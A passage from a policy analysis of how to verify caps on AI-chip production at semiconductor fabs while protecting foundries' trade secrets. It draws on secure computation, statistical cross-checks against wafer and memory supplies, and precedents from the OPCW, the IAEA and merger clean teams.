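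The method works at a useful scale. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to measure pay gaps between men and women, and between racial groups, without seeing any employer's payroll. Software from Boston University splits each employer's data into pieces and masks them with random numbers. The council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* reports that 134 companies took part in 2021, with 156,000 employees and $17.4 billion in annual wages. Those employees made up 14% of the Greater Boston workforce, according to Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*. The council was still publishing results in 2025.

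The same software would protect foundries less than employers, because it protects only the inputs. *A Formal Model for Secure Multiparty Computation* (2023) explains that the guarantees do not cover the result that the participants choose to disclose. An average across more than a hundred employers reveals little about any one of them, but with only three foundries, B can still arrive at its estimate of 930.

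Repeated totals reveal more than a single total. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) uses the Boston study to motivate its analysis of what someone can learn when the same calculation runs again on overlapping data. For example, if foundry C joined the scheme in the second month and the total rose from 970 to 1,000 while A's and B's output stayed the same, the difference would reveal C's 30 units. A foundry that corrected an earlier figure would reveal the size of the correction in the same way.

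The foundries could hide more by computing only whether their total is below the cap. B could then no longer subtract its own figure from the total, but the verifier would have no number to compare with other evidence.

The method also doesn't ensure that companies report truthfully. If A enters 800 instead of 900, the calculation correctly produces a total of 900, and nobody can see which figure was wrong. The outside firms that work for WSTS can at least question a company about an odd number. Requiring zero-knowledge proofs could ensure that each foundry's entry lies within a plausible range, but a false entry can fall within that range too.

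Ordinary pooling doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The ESD Alliance's *Market Statistics Service 2018 Summary Report*, which covers companies that make chip design software, notes that an accounting firm compiled the data "without audit" and could take no responsibility for its accuracy. The lack of an audit matters little for market research, because companies join to get accurate statistics and gain nothing obvious by misreporting, but a foundry subject to a production cap could gain a great deal by underreporting its output.

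### A diversion inside a national total

A national total can hide cheating at one fab even if the verifier has good evidence to compare it with. Suppose a country has eight fabs like the invented one, each making 1,228,500 working AI dies a quarter. One of them understates its yield by five percentage points, as in the earlier example, and hides 94,500 dies that quarter. The hidden dies are 7.7% of that fab's output but less than 1% of the country's.

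Suppose also that the verifier can estimate each fab's output from its supplies with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 4%, and investigates any declaration that falls short of the estimate by more than twice the typical error. If the errors at different fabs are independent and follow a bell curve, they partly cancel out in the national total. Even so, far more undeclared output could go unnoticed in the total than in the figures for each fab.

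| | Figures for the cheating fab | National total |
|---|---|---|
| True output in a quarter | 1.23 million dies | 9.83 million dies |
| Typical error of the estimate | 49,000 dies | 139,000 dies |
| Chance that the shortfall starts an investigation that quarter | 47% | 9% |
| Chance over four quarters | 92% | 32% |

The 4% is invented, and the national figures are optimistic because the verifier could misjudge something all eight fabs share, such as the usual yield of their process. The errors would then add up, and the typical error in the national total would be about 393,000 dies, four times the amount the fab is hiding.

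Reporting figures for each fab also has drawbacks. An honest fab would have a 2.3% chance of a false alarm each quarter, so with eight fabs the verifier would investigate an innocent one about every five or six quarters. The figures would also reveal how much AI production a company such as TSMC does at each site.

### What delay protects and what it costs

A foundry can make its figures less valuable to competitors by releasing them late. Delay matters most for figures on individual products, since a jump in wafer starts can reveal an upcoming launch. It matters less for figures on a company's overall business, because companies listed in Taiwan already publish their sales every month.

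Fabrication takes about three months, so wafers that a fab starts in January leave it in April and still need packaging. If the fab reported its January to March starts at the end of June, competitors would learn about a new chip from the report only when the chip was on sale or nearly ready.

Suppose the invented fab secretly started 770 extra wafers a month from January, enough for about 31,500 working dies. The verifier could notice this by comparing the fab's declared starts with its deliveries of blank wafers. With prompt monthly reports, it would see the gap at the beginning of February, when the first extra wafers still had two months of processing left and inspectors could find them inside the fab. With the delayed quarterly report, the gap would appear at the end of June, after about 2,300 extra wafers carrying 94,600 working dies had left the building.

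The fab could reduce one risk of delay by sending the verifier a cryptographic commitment to each month's figures straight away and opening it in June. It then could not change its January figure after learning what its suppliers had reported. But the verifier would still not discover the extra wafers until six months after the first went into production.

### Checking totals against supplies

Totals are most useful to a verifier when two unrelated companies have to account for the same material. A foundry that reports too few chips must also explain what happened to the wafers and memory it bought, or persuade its suppliers to lie as well.

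SEMI, an association of companies that supply chipmakers, already collects confidential figures from its members and publishes totals. These include monthly shipments of silicon wafers, with separate figures for Taiwan, and quarterly sales of gases and light-sensitive coatings. Most of its programmes cover more than 80% of their industries, but a cheating fab could buy from suppliers that don't take part.

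A regional wafer total is also too coarse to reveal extra production at one fab. The OECD puts Taiwan's capacity for advanced logic at the equivalent of 1.55 million 200 mm wafers a month, or about 690,000 of the 300 mm wafers that advanced fabs use. The 770 extra wafers in the example equal only 0.1% of that capacity but 7.7% of the hypothetical fab's 10,000 declared starts, so the verifier would need delivery totals for each fab. Even then, it would have to allow for changes in stock and for the wafers that fabs use to test their machines.

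High-bandwidth memory gives a better check. If the invented fab's chip needs five stacks of memory, as Nvidia's H100 does, a month's true output of 409,500 chips needs 2,047,500 stacks. If the fab understated its yield and declared only 378,000 chips, these would account for 1,890,000 stacks, leaving 157,500 unexplained, enough for the 31,500 hidden chips. The verifier would have to subtract faulty stacks and those still in storage, and a cheat could try to stockpile memory before monitoring began.

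The memory makers would also reveal less than foundries would, as long as none of them dominates the total. If their shares were, hypothetically, 50%, 30% and 20%, the second-largest could subtract its own share from the total, but its best estimate of the leader's share would be 70%. That is 20 points too high, so the total would pass a 10% rule. With only three companies, however, any two could still work out the third's figure by sharing their own. Samsung makes both memory and logic chips, so it would not be an independent source on its own foundry.

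Packaging figures would be less useful as an independent check. TSMC makes the dies for AI chips and also does most of the advanced packaging, so it could report matching false figures for both steps. A total for the packaging industry would also expose TSMC's output almost as clearly as a total for the foundries.

A gap between two totals can have innocent causes, so the verifier should treat it as a reason to look more closely. It could first ask for each fab's figures, then send inspectors under managed access if those did not explain the gap. The agreement would have to set how large a gap entitles the verifier to do this, or each request would become a political dispute. Statistical offices keep the value of *p* in their rule secret so that nobody can use it to narrow down a hidden figure. A verifier has a similar reason to keep its threshold from the foundries, since a fab that knew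 the threshold could hide slightly less than that amount each quarter. But the governments that negotiated the threshold would know it and could tell their own companies.

No workable threshold would be low enough to catch a small theft. The working dies in one carrier of 25 wafers make up less than 0.1% of the invented fab's quarterly output, which is well within the error of any estimate based on supplies. Inspectors would still have to look for missing carriers inside the fab.

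## Trusted third parties: who may hold the secrets

A trusted third party is a person or body, neither a competitor nor a rival state, that sees the secret data and reports only a conclusion. At the invented fab, it could read the full production records, count some of the wafers and dies, and tell the verifier whether the month's output was within the limit. The verifier would not learn the yield or the customer's name.

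Unlike a sealed instrument, a person can ask follow-up questions and notice that a storeroom is missing from the building's plan, but a foundry can't erase what that person remembers afterwards.

A trusted third party needs to be independent, with no stake in the result of the verification, competent enough to tell a true record from a false one, and discreet about everything except the result. A machine supplier may be highly competent but depend on TSMC's orders. An accountant with no experience of fabs may be independent and discreet but accept a forged wafer log. An American inspector at SMIC would readily report an undeclared lot, but might also tell the US government which machines SMIC uses.

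The verifier cares most that the third party is independent and competent, while the foundry cares most that it keeps the foundry's secrets. If either chose the third party alone, the other would have good reason to object.

### The candidates

The answers in the last column are judgements, since neither government has said whom it would accept.

| Candidate | What it already sees | Who pays it | Whom it could betray | Could the US and China both accept it? |
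|---|---|---|---|---|
| International secretariat | Declarations and plants in other industries, but no fab's output | Member states | The foundry, by leaking to a member state | Probably, since both belong to the OPCW and the IAEA |
| Audit firm | Sales by customer, stocks and the value of machines | The audited company | The foundry, by helping other clients, or the verifier, by approving false records | Perhaps, if each side could check its work |
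| Equipment maker | How its machines run, and some process settings | The foundry | The foundry, by helping its rivals, or the verifier, by protecting a customer | Unlikely, because the main suppliers are in the US, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Teardown laboratory | Finished chips | Chip companies, patent lawyers and investors | The chip's designer, by selling what it finds | Only if each side had its own laboratory |
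| Paired inspectors | Nothing yet | Their governments | The foundry, by reporting to their governments | Possibly, but Taiwan would probably refuse the Chinese inspector |

An international secretariat is the most politically acceptable candidate, but it would have to hire people who understand fabs. Its funding would also limit its independence. The United States and China are the two largest contributors to the United Nations budget, and the OPCW divides its costs on a similar scale. A chip agency funded the same way would depend most on the two governments it had to judge.

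Audit firms already check whether a company's records match its inventory and sales, which is close to what a verifier needs. But for more than a decade China kept American regulators from inspecting the audit files of Chinese companies listed in the United States, partly on secrecy grounds. It allowed inspections in 2022, when those companies faced removal from American stock exchanges. Audit firms have also failed to keep secrets. A partner at PwC Australia who had signed confidentiality agreements while advising the government on new tax rules shared the plans with colleagues, and the firm used them to win clients. The regulator banned him for two years, and in 2023 PwC sold its Australian government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

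Equipment makers know the most because their engineers work inside the fab. Their lithography machines also record the wafers they expose, and a verifier could compare those records with the fab's declaration. But a supplier that reported a cheating customer would lose sales, and the Tokyo Electron case shows that a supplier's employee may want a foundry's secrets for his own work. It may be safest for these companies to help design the check and let someone else read the results.

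A teardown laboratory can identify a chip, so it could help confirm that a die declared as a phone processor is one, but it can't count how many other chips exist. TechInsights, the Canadian company that found TSMC's die in a Huawei processor, does this kind of work, but China put it on its unreliable entity list in October 2025.

Laboratories can also learn a designer's secrets. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) describes a full check, in which analysts take a chip apart, recover the patterns on the die and compare them with the design. Software that recognises the patterns must be trained on example images, which reveal the design. The paper proposes training it instead on artificial images, generated from a few real ones with the circuit heavily distorted. In a test on real microscope images, software trained only on artificial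 images did better than software trained on the small set of real ones. A designer could therefore give outside laboratories the trained software without the original images. A laboratory that takes a real chip apart still sees its layout, so the method mainly protects the training images.

Brazil and Argentina, rivals that had both run secretive nuclear programmes, created a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, and the IAEA also inspects both countries. ABACC's inspectors normally work for their own countries' nuclear institutions and serve the agency during missions.

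A chip agreement could send an American and a Chinese inspector into each fab together, so that neither government would have to trust the other's account of the visit. This is the worst arrangement for the foundry, because both inspectors' governments would be eager to learn what they had seen. Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other's nuclear facilities, had less to lose commercially, but Brazil still hid its enrichment centrifuges behind panels in a 2004 dispute with the IAEA, citing industrial secrets.

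Splitting the secrets between candidates would protect them better than relying on one. An audit firm could hold the invented fab's wafer count while the secretariat held its die count, and the two could use a secure computation to check whether the counts were consistent. Anyone who wanted the yield would then need a leak from both. If each had a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the other, the chance that both leaked that year would be one in 2,500.

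### The Oxford proposal

Researchers linked to Oxford's AI Governance Initiative have proposed new bodies for checking chip production. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on whether a finished chip is what its designer intended or whether someone tampered with it along the way. They trace the most damaging opportunities for an attack from design through manufacturing, evaluate existing countermeasures, and conclude that no single technique gives enough protection.

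They recommend several layers of defence, with higher assurance for more critical chips and the strictest checks on the products and stages of work where a successful attack would do the most harm. Because the industry is opaque, they suggest that neutral third-party verification authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing could help. They want shared, auditable checks that work across borders, even between geopolitical competitors.

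Much of this would also help count chips. An authority that could follow a wafer through production to look for tampering would also know that the wafer existed. In SEMI's *Silicon Provenance*, a speaker from AMD makes a similar case for independent audits of records that follow a chip from raw wafer to finished device. Tiers would also be useful for a count, since a verifier could closely watch the lines that make AI chips and check older lines only to confirm that they can't make them.

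Counting chips differs from detecting tampering in two ways. A foundry usually wants to help find tampering, because an altered chip harms its customer and its reputation, but in a count the foundry is the main suspect. An analyst can also check for tampering by examining the suspicious chip, which isn't possible when a chip has left the fab without a record. A counting authority would therefore need its own access to the fab, and could not rely on records and samples that the foundry chose to provide.

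Federated learning lets several organisations train software together while each keeps its own data, but it isn't private enough by itself. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) tested it on microscope images of chips and found that it improved the software. The study also found that an attacker could reconstruct sensitive data from the updates the participants exchanged.

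*BlindMarket* (2026) avoids using a third party. It lets the buyer of a ready-made circuit design check that the design behaves as promised before paying, while both sides keep their information private. This works because the design is a file, whereas counting wafers still requires people or instruments on site.

Any neutral authority would also depend on a political agreement. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for monitoring AI computing between rival states, leaves chip tracking out of scope. It describes tracking as a very important problem whose solutions look more political than technical.

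### How existing bodies deter leaks

The OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels according to the harm a leak could do:

- "Restricted" information could harm the interests of a state or company.
- "Protected" information could do substantial damage. Examples include unpublished details of production processes.
- "Highly Protected" information could do serious damage. Examples include specific process settings and a detailed list of customers with the quantities each one bought.

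Most of what a foundry wants to hide would belong in the top level. But member states still receive the declarations the treaty entitles them to, even those classified as Highly Protected. If a chip agreement copied this rule, the Chinese government could receive TSMC's production figures. For the secretariat to act as a real third party, the agreement would have to let it keep the declarations to itself and send governments only its conclusions.

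The OPCW also limits what its staff can see. Each job description specifies which confidential information the job requires, and managers assess how well employees protect it. The secretariat must notify a country at least 30 days before an employee gains access to confidential information about it.

If a member state alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate. An employee under suspicion can lose access to information, or even their salary, during the investigation. If the leaker has left, the Director-General can issue a written censure, ban them from future OPCW jobs or take away financial entitlements such as money in the staff savings fund. None of these penalties would stop a former inspector from joining a chipmaker.

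A state that disputes the findings can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of five world regions. The commission first tries to mediate, and if that fails it can recommend a solution. Its recommendations are not binding, but two states in a dispute can agree in advance to accept its decision. The commission held its 27th annual meeting in October 2025 (OPCW, *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025), but there appears to be no public record of it ever settling a case.

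Companies can't bring a case themselves. Under the same rules, Samsung would need South Korea to act for it, and TSMC would need a member state willing to act for a company in Taiwan.

The IAEA has similar duties. Its statute forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets they learn through their work, and the Additional Protocol requires it to have procedures for dealing with breaches. States can also reject individual inspectors. They can use this right to keep out someone they have reason to distrust, but also to weaken inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors. The agency's head said they were about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran.

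### Known breaches

The OPCW's best-known leak concerned an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. In May 2019 a website published an internal assessment by an inspector who doubted that two gas cylinders at the scene had fallen from the air.

Outside investigators interviewed 29 people, and the OPCW published the findings in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). The inspector had given university professors a USB drive that he said contained only public material, but a forensic examination found Highly Protected documents and images on it. A second inspector had continued to discuss Highly Protected information with staff after leaving the organisation. Both men refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish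 who had sent the assessment to the website. The OPCW responded with compulsory training, yearly declarations by staff that they understood their duties, and a review of its rules.

It also censured both men, but one of them, Brendan Whelan, appealed to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), which is highly critical of Whelan, reports that the judges found fault with the disciplinary procedure and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had asked for. Whelan (2026), who considers himself a whistleblower, writes that the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction. The tribunal did not decide what had happened in Douma.

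The secrets concerned an investigation rather than a company, but the case is still relevant to foundries. The OPCW investigated the leak of documents for about seven months and had computer files to examine, but could not identify the website's source. If someone passed on a foundry's yield in conversation, they would leave far less evidence.

The affair also showed a weakness in reporting only conclusions. Al-Bab argues that the OPCW's secrecy about its evidence and experts left room for accusations that it had chosen its conclusion in advance. A third party that cleared the invented fab could face the same suspicion from a government that wanted a different answer. That government would need a way to question the finding, such as having a second team examine the same data under the same secrecy rules.

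Member states can break confidentiality too. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a nearby car park. The next day Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly quoted a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* says that Russia had secretly obtained the report from a Swiss laboratory working for the OPCW. Lavrov presented a trace of another chemical as significant, but it came from a control sample the OPCW had included to test the laboratory.

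Governments have also used inspectors as cover for spying. In the 1990s American intelligence used UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that was dismantling Iraq's banned weapons, to listen to Iraqi communications. Newspapers exposed this in January 1999, and the Security Council replaced the commission that December. The new body employed its inspectors directly, whereas UNSCOM had relied heavily on staff lent by governments. A chip agency would have good reason to employ its own inspectors too, which counts against the ABACC model.

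### Clean teams in mergers

Companies that plan to merge face a problem much like the verifier's. They need to compare prices, costs and customers to judge whether the deal makes sense, but competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other before it closes. They often use a clean team, a small group that sees both companies' data and reports to managers in general terms:

1. Lawyers decide which data is too sensitive to share directly.
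2. The companies choose the team, usually outside lawyers and consultants, sometimes with retired employees or staff who have no role in pricing or sales.
3. The team analyses the data in a separate, restricted file store.
4. Lawyers check its report and remove anything that would reveal one company's figures to the other.
5. If the deal fails, the team returns or destroys the data, and its members may have to stay out of certain jobs for an agreed period.

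A chip agency could use most of these steps, and checking the report before release would be especially valuable. For example, the staff who studied the invented fab's records might write that output was within the limit "despite an unusually low yield", and a reviewer would delete that phrase.

Regulators punish companies that bypass such safeguards. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million for taking control of PT Portugal too early. Part of the case was that Altice had received detailed commercial information without a confidentiality agreement. Courts later reduced the fine slightly.

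A merger is an easier setting, though, because both companies want the deal, the work lasts months, and national courts can enforce the contracts. A chip agency would hold secrets for years on behalf of governments that might want those secrets for their own companies.

### Who would pay for a leak

A leaked process could cost a foundry far more than the agency responsible could pay. SMIC settled two trade secret disputes with TSMC by agreeing to pay $175 million in 2005 and another $200 million, plus shares, in 2009. Either payment exceeds the OPCW's annual budget of roughly €80 million to €90 million. A leaked yield could be almost as expensive. At $15,000 a wafer, the invented fab sells $1.8 billion of wafers a year, so if customers used the leaked yield to bargain prices down by 5%, the fab would lose $90 million a year.

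The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) recorded that nobody had made further proposals on compensation for leaks, and it recommended more study. The OPCW's confidentiality policy, as revised in 2017, still contains no compensation scheme and leaves the subject to separate agreements with member states.

Suing the leaker would help little. The OPCW's Director-General can lift an employee's immunity, but only for a serious breach, and only after establishing who was responsible and that the leak caused damage. If the leaker lived in a country outside the treaty, the OPCW could only encourage that country to act. Even if a lawsuit succeeded, an inspector could not pay $200 million.

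Proving that an inspector leaked a secret is the greater difficulty, because the foundry's own staff know the same secrets. Suppose 200 employees and five inspectors know a yield that appears in a competitor's files. If each is equally likely to be the source, the chance that an inspector leaked it is 5/205, or about 2.4%. A court that required the foundry to show that an inspector was probably responsible would award nothing, while a fund that paid in proportion to the probability would pay about $4.9 million of a $200 million loss.

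The agency could make leaks easier to trace by giving each inspector a copy of a document with small differences in wording or layout. Changing the figures would be a mistake, because a difference of 0.1 percentage points in yield would change the calculated output by 630 dies a month, about 39 times the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold. Differences in wording or layout would not, however, identify someone who leaked the yield from memory.

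Insurance would spread the cost of a leak, but insurers have little history for setting a price. The average annual loss from a $200 million leak would be $1 million if the chance each year were one in 200, and $10 million if it were one in 20. Nothing in the OPCW's record on trade secrets shows which estimate is closer. An insurer would also demand proof of the leak's source before paying, and might refuse to cover spying by a government.

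Governments could guarantee payment instead. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, a country first claims compensation from the international organisation responsible. If the organisation doesn't pay the agreed or awarded sum within six months, the country can claim from the member states that have joined the convention. A chip agreement could copy this, with the United States presenting TSMC's claims. But a leaked yield figure is much harder to trace than a crashed satellite. Splitting the payment equally would also do little to deter spying. If a stolen recipe caused $1 billion in damage and the United States and China each paid half, China would pay $500 million for a recipe that might be worth more than that to SMIC.

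Restrictions on inspectors' careers are cheaper, and they work before any damage occurs. The agency could ban former inspectors from working for chipmakers or their suppliers for two years and pay them during that time. If 20 inspectors left each year and each received $250,000 a year, the payments would cost $10 million annually. The agency could also withhold part of inspectors' salaries for several years and keep the money if they broke the rules, much as the OPCW can with its savings fund. A two-year ban would protect secrets about yields better than secrets about recipes.

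Limits on nationality are harder to justify. Excluding Americans, Chinese, Taiwanese, South Koreans, Japanese and Dutch would remove most of the people with relevant experience, yet it would still allow a Swiss engineer who had spent 15 years at Samsung. An inspector's past employers, investments and family ties are better indicators of where their loyalties might lie.

### Where the inspectors would come from

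Foundries could object, largely correctly, that almost anyone who understands an advanced fab has worked for a competitor or a supplier. The Oxford proposal illustrates this, since its lead author works for ASML, where he collaborates with major chipmakers on production control systems, according to AIGI's *Aytunç Ilhan*. That experience makes him well qualified to write about fabs, but a foundry might not want a competitor's supplier to read its records.

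The agency would need fewer such people than the objection suggests. Counting carriers, checking seals and comparing delivery notes with stock records require training but no knowledge of process engineering. Statisticians can choose the samples, and accountants can examine the order books. The agency would need process engineers only for a few tasks, such as judging whether a machine could make more wafers than the fab claims or whether a sudden rise in scrap is plausible.

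For those tasks, the agency could recruit retired engineers, university researchers and people from companies that make older or more specialised chips. Imec, a Belgian research centre where competing chipmakers develop future processes, has staff with technical knowledge and practice in keeping rivals' secrets apart. However, retired engineers may still own shares in their former employers, and experience with older chips doesn't always apply to the newest processes.

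The agency could also keep its experts away from the most sensitive data. Suppose the invented fab reports that a faulty machine ruined 300 wafers in one week. An inspector without a process background could collect the maintenance record, remove the fab's name and the recipe settings, and ask an expert outside the fab whether such a fault could ruin that many wafers. The expert might still guess the company, since few fabs make AI chips, but would see only one incident and not the whole production line. If the expert needed the missing settings to answer, the fab could choose which approved expert saw them.

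Training would take time, so the agency would have to start before an agreement came into force. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues more generally that investing in verification now can make later agreements possible. The first inspectors could learn at a fab that makes older chips, where a mistake would do the foundry less harm.

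## Can output be checked without giving the secrets away?

A foundry that intends to report honestly could still refuse inspection. Its argument would run as follows:

1. To verify output, inspectors need certain facts about production.
2. Those facts reveal the foundry's secrets.
3. Whoever holds the secrets will eventually leak them.
4. The foundry would lose more from a leak than it gains from verification.

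The conclusion that the foundry should refuse follows only if all four claims hold for the same facts, and they don't. The recipe is the most valuable secret, but it isn't needed for a count. The yield does matter to the count, but it goes out of date quickly.

### A count does not need the recipe

Counting chips requires knowing the wafer starts, dies per wafer, yield and type of chip, but not the recipe. Inspectors might glimpse parts of the recipe during a visit, but that risk justifies keeping them away from the machines, not refusing a count.

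Inspectors can check what goes into and comes out of a secret process, as they do at Georges Besse II, a French uranium enrichment plant. Its centrifuges split uranium into an enriched product and a depleted remainder called tails, and their design is a closely guarded industrial secret. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) explains that the operator weighs each cylinder of uranium connected to the plant and shares the weights with inspectors every 10 minutes. The operator doesn't let inspectors connect directly to the scales, because a continuous reading could expose commercial information and details of the centrifuges.

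The inspectors' software checks that the uranium going in equals the product and tails coming out, so an undeclared cylinder would create a mismatch. The IAEA has used the system since November 2020 and needs 60% fewer inspection days than before. Inspectors still make unannounced visits to confirm that the data are genuine.

This precedent supports the case for protecting recipes but not the case for protecting yields, because the inspectors learn how much the plant produces. It is also an easy test, because France already has nuclear weapons and so has little reason to divert uranium from a civilian plant.

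### How harmless figures combine

The yield is harder to protect because an outsider can calculate it from two figures that reveal little separately. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each country to register the type, quantity and location of the AI chips in its monitored clusters, and to update the register every 90 days. Suppose the register lists 409,500 new chips from one month of the invented fab's production. Someone who also knows that the fab started 10,000 wafers with 63 dies each can divide one figure by the other:

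409,500 / 630,000 = 0.65

The wafer count and the chip count can both come from sources other than the fab. The supplier of its blank wafers knows how many it delivered, and an inspector who counts wafer carriers on the production floor can estimate monthly starts. Memory makers could work out the number of chips from the memory stacks they supplied. Removing the yield from the declaration would therefore achieve little if the same people could see both counts and calculate the yield from them.

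Failures in packaging make the calculated yield only slightly less accurate. If 3% of the chips failed at that stage, the register would list about 397,200 and the calculation would give a yield of 63%.

Serial numbers could reveal the yield even without data on wafer starts. The blogger nacicankaya writes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that manufacturers burn an identifier into each die while it is still on the wafer, typically recording the production lot, the wafer and the die's position. The draft treaty calls for "serial or other unique identifiers" where they exist. If the register used the identifiers on the dies, a reader could map the registered dies on each wafer. A wafer with 41 registered dies out of 63 had a yield of 65%, and the gaps would show where the other dies had failed. A ring of gaps around the edge would suggest that a production step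 treats the wafer unevenly.

The register should therefore use random serial numbers, and the fab should keep the table that links them to the dies. To guard against later changes to such records, nacicankaya suggests that TSMC publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of its whole archive and update it with each batch. The fingerprint would not reveal identifiers or batch sizes. If an employee then altered an entry to help smugglers, the archive would no longer match the fingerprint. However, the fingerprint wouldn't expose chips that TSMC had left out from the start. The post calls this scenario "somewhat contrived" for past production, but under a production cap, leaving chips out would be an obvious way to cheat.

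### What it costs to hide the yield

A foundry could offer a range instead of an exact yield. If the verifier knows only that the yield is between 55% and 75%, the invented fab's 630,000 dies a month could include between 346,500 and 472,500 working ones, a difference of 126,000 that the verifier can't account for. A fab with a true yield of 75% could hide all 126,000 by declaring 55%, and the invented fab, at 65%, could hide 63,000.

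Narrowing the range doesn't solve the problem, because each percentage point of yield represents 6,300 dies. To reduce the uncertainty to the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold, the verifier would have to know the yield to within about 0.003 percentage points.

Garner and Whitaker simulated a similar trade-off for nuclear inspections in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Weight Data*. They modelled a hypothetical enrichment plant whose inspectors receive cylinder weights only at intervals. With one reading every 24 hours, the inspectors often miss the moments when a cylinder is completely full or empty, and the errors add up to 3,563 kg of uranium-235 a year. A reading every three hours reduces the total to about 37 kg, below the 75 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity in low-enriched uranium. Hourly readings remove the error, as long as the hoses attached to the cylinders don't affect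 the scales.

Garner and Whitaker also suggest taking a reading whenever the door of a weighing station opens or closes. Inspectors would then get the weights they need for the balance without a detailed record of everything in between. A fab could similarly report what enters and leaves each stage, but not what happens inside it.

### Counting good dies and scrap under seal

Instead of estimating how many dies work, the verifier could have sealed instruments count both the good ones and the rejects. Every die on a finished wafer goes either to packaging or to scrap:

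630,000 dies tested = 409,500 sent to packaging + 220,500 scrapped

Sealed counters at the two exits from the test area would store the number of chips that left through each. They would report only whether the two numbers added up to the total number of chips on the wafers that came in.

The fab would still have to destroy its rejects under supervision, in case any of them worked. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts a finished chip as working, even if it is broken, until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction. The same rule would suit dies, and it would also settle which partly defective ones count as working, because any die the fab kept would count.

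Even the weight of the scrap could reveal the yield. Each die weighs about 1.5 grams at the full thickness of a wafer, so the rejects weigh about 320 kg a month. Anyone who weighed them could estimate how many dies had failed. The fab would therefore need to destroy the scrap inside a sealed machine, or mix it with other silicon waste first.

Sealed counting would keep the yield out of a declaration that every member government might read, but some people could still work it out. The designer that ordered the chips generally knows the yield already. Inspectors who count carriers can estimate wafer starts, so they shouldn't also see the register. A government that receives the register could estimate the yield fairly well if its own companies supply the fab's blank wafers.

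An agreement could cap the number of AI dies made, whether or not they work, so that the verifier would not need to know the yield. This would reward foundries for reducing waste, but it would control the supply of chips less tightly. If the invented fab's yield rose from 65% to 75%, the same wafers would provide 63,000 more chips a month, an increase of 15%. The verifier would still need to know what happened to the rejects, because some of them might work.

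### Would the secrets leak?

Secrets held by an inspection body would probably leak if they were kept long enough. If the body had a 2% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. But a ten-year-old yield figure is of little use to a competitor, so the main risk for yields is the 2% chance each year that recent figures leak. Recipes stay valuable for longer, but counting a fab's output doesn't require giving anyone outside the fab a copy of them.

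Baker argues that, with enough preparation, secrecy concerns about an AI treaty would be no harder to manage than those in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Other states have allowed inspectors and video cameras near sensitive centrifuges. Under the New START treaty, inspectors counted a missile's warheads while a soft cover hid their technical features. The IAEA reported in 1998 that there had been no substantiated leaks of its inspection information since 1970.

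Baker's argument is mainly about inspecting AI chips in data centres. Baker mentions only briefly that similar concerns could arise with chip-making machines. Foundries differ from nuclear sites in several relevant ways.

The first is commercial. Enrichment companies have trade secrets too, but the greatest fear about a centrifuge design is that a state will use it to make weapons. A foundry's leaked yield figures would be useful to many companies and hard to trace, so a record with no known leaks would be less reassuring than it is for enrichment.

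Chip technology also changes faster, which makes old secrets less valuable but creates new ones every month and leaves less time to develop inspection methods. Work on the system at Georges Besse II began in 2008, 12 years before the IAEA started using it. A leading foundry introduces several process generations in that time.

Finally, very few firms make advanced AI chips. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, so an anonymous figure could come from many of them, whereas an anonymous figure about advanced AI chips would almost certainly come from TSMC.

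In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections as highly feasible in less than a year, but this rating doesn't answer these concerns. "High" means only that they knew of no major technological hurdles. All their estimates also assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and with that much, governments could overrule a foundry's objections. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

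The rating is more plausible for a crude first version. Before the new system at Georges Besse II, inspectors came every month and the operator had to keep cylinders on site for them to check. A fab could start the same way, by holding its finished wafers until the next monthly visit. The average wafer would wait about two weeks, and at $15,000 a wafer, the hypothetical fab would have about $75 million of stock waiting for inspection.

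### Who loses and who gains

If a leaked yield costs the invented fab $90 million and the chance of a leak is 2% a year, the average cost is $1.8 million a year, or 0.1% of its sales. A stolen recipe could cost far more, but inspectors would never hold the fab's recipes.

Verification mainly benefits governments. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 account of Scher and Thiergart's work, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres because the supply chain has many bottlenecks. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden data centres become harder to detect as violations require less computing power, whereas tracking new chips remains workable. An agreement therefore depends more on counting chips at the fab when smaller clusters are dangerous.

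A foundry would get little of this benefit, so even a loss of 0.1% could be a good reason to refuse. The strongest argument for refusing is therefore that the foundry could lose more than it gains. Governments can change that balance with penalties and rewards, but they first need an inspection method that keeps the losses small.

### A layered design for the invented fab

A verifier could combine several protections so that, as far as possible, nobody outside the fab receives both the number of dies made and the number that work. Nobody has built such a system, but the table applies the idea to the invented fab.

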